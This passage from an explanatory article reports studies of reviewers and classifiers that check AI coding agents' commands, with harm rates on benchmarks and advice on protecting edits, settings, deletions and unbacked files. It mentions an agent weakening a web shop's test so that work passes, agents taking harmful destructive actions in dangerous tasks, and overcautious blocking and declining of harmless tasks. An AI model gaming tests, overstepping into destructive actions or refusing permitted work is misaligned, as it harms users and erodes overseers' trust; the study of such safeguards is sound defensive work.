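| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without any reviewer, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The model could prevent most of this harm by being suspicious, but then it also blocked more than half of the tasks' harmless counterparts. When it saw the actual effects, it avoided nearly all of those false alarms and still prevented most of the harm. In one task, the report of effects showed that a deployment tool had replaced a source file with the comment "removed". The agent then copied the files itself and completed the deployment safely.

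With auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent, so this isn't an estimate for the product as Anthropic ships it. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper in the same setup, harm fell to 6.9%.

The study also independently tested YoloFS, with which 35.3% of the 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm. The agent reversed changes in 66 of the tasks, and 33 of the 36 in which it reversed nothing ended in harm. No real users took part, so the results don't account for changes that a person would have rejected in the final review. They still suggest that a separate reviewer is more reliable than the agent that proposed the command.

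On another benchmark, with 682 tasks and more varied dangers, Caper reduced the harm rate from 19.7% without approval to 6.7%. The share of tasks completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%, because the agent more often declined or stopped to ask. The median approval took 3.2 seconds.

Caper can't guarantee that a program will behave the same way the next time it runs, and a weaker reviewing model allowed slightly more harm with Caper's report than without it. Caper also doesn't review file edits, so it would not catch the web shop's weakened test. Nobody has yet tested whether such reports would help people at a prompt, though the experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives some reason to think they would.

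### Ordinary edits, settings, deletions and files without a backup

For ordinary edits to files in Git, it makes sense for the developer to let the agent save its work and then review the diff. The developer should commit their own work first, so that Git has the latest version. In the web shop, the review should compare the old test with the new one, since neither a sandbox nor auto mode would stop the agent from weakening the test. A forced confirmation for test files is worth adding only if the developer will read it.

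Settings files need protection before they are changed, because a program may act on a new setting immediately. A sandbox can stop shell commands from changing settings outside the project, and confirmation can be required for settings changes made with the editing tool. These changes should be rare enough that the developer can read each prompt, which should list the other projects the setting affects.

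Staging works best for deletions, because the user can see which files a command removed while the originals still exist. If staging isn't available, the agent can work on a disposable copy of the project in a sandbox that can't reach the original. This isolation matters because links in the copy led to the live files in the September case. A reviewer that sees a command's effects would add protection, but a prompt that shows only the command adds little.

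If a file has no backup, the best protection is to make one before the agent starts and keep it where the agent can't change it. A version history such as Dropbox's would work. If that isn't possible, the file should be read-only, or the harness should ask before any change and name the file in the prompt. A backup of `.env` protects against deletion but not against a leak, so the agent also shouldn't have access to the passwords in that file unless the task needs them.
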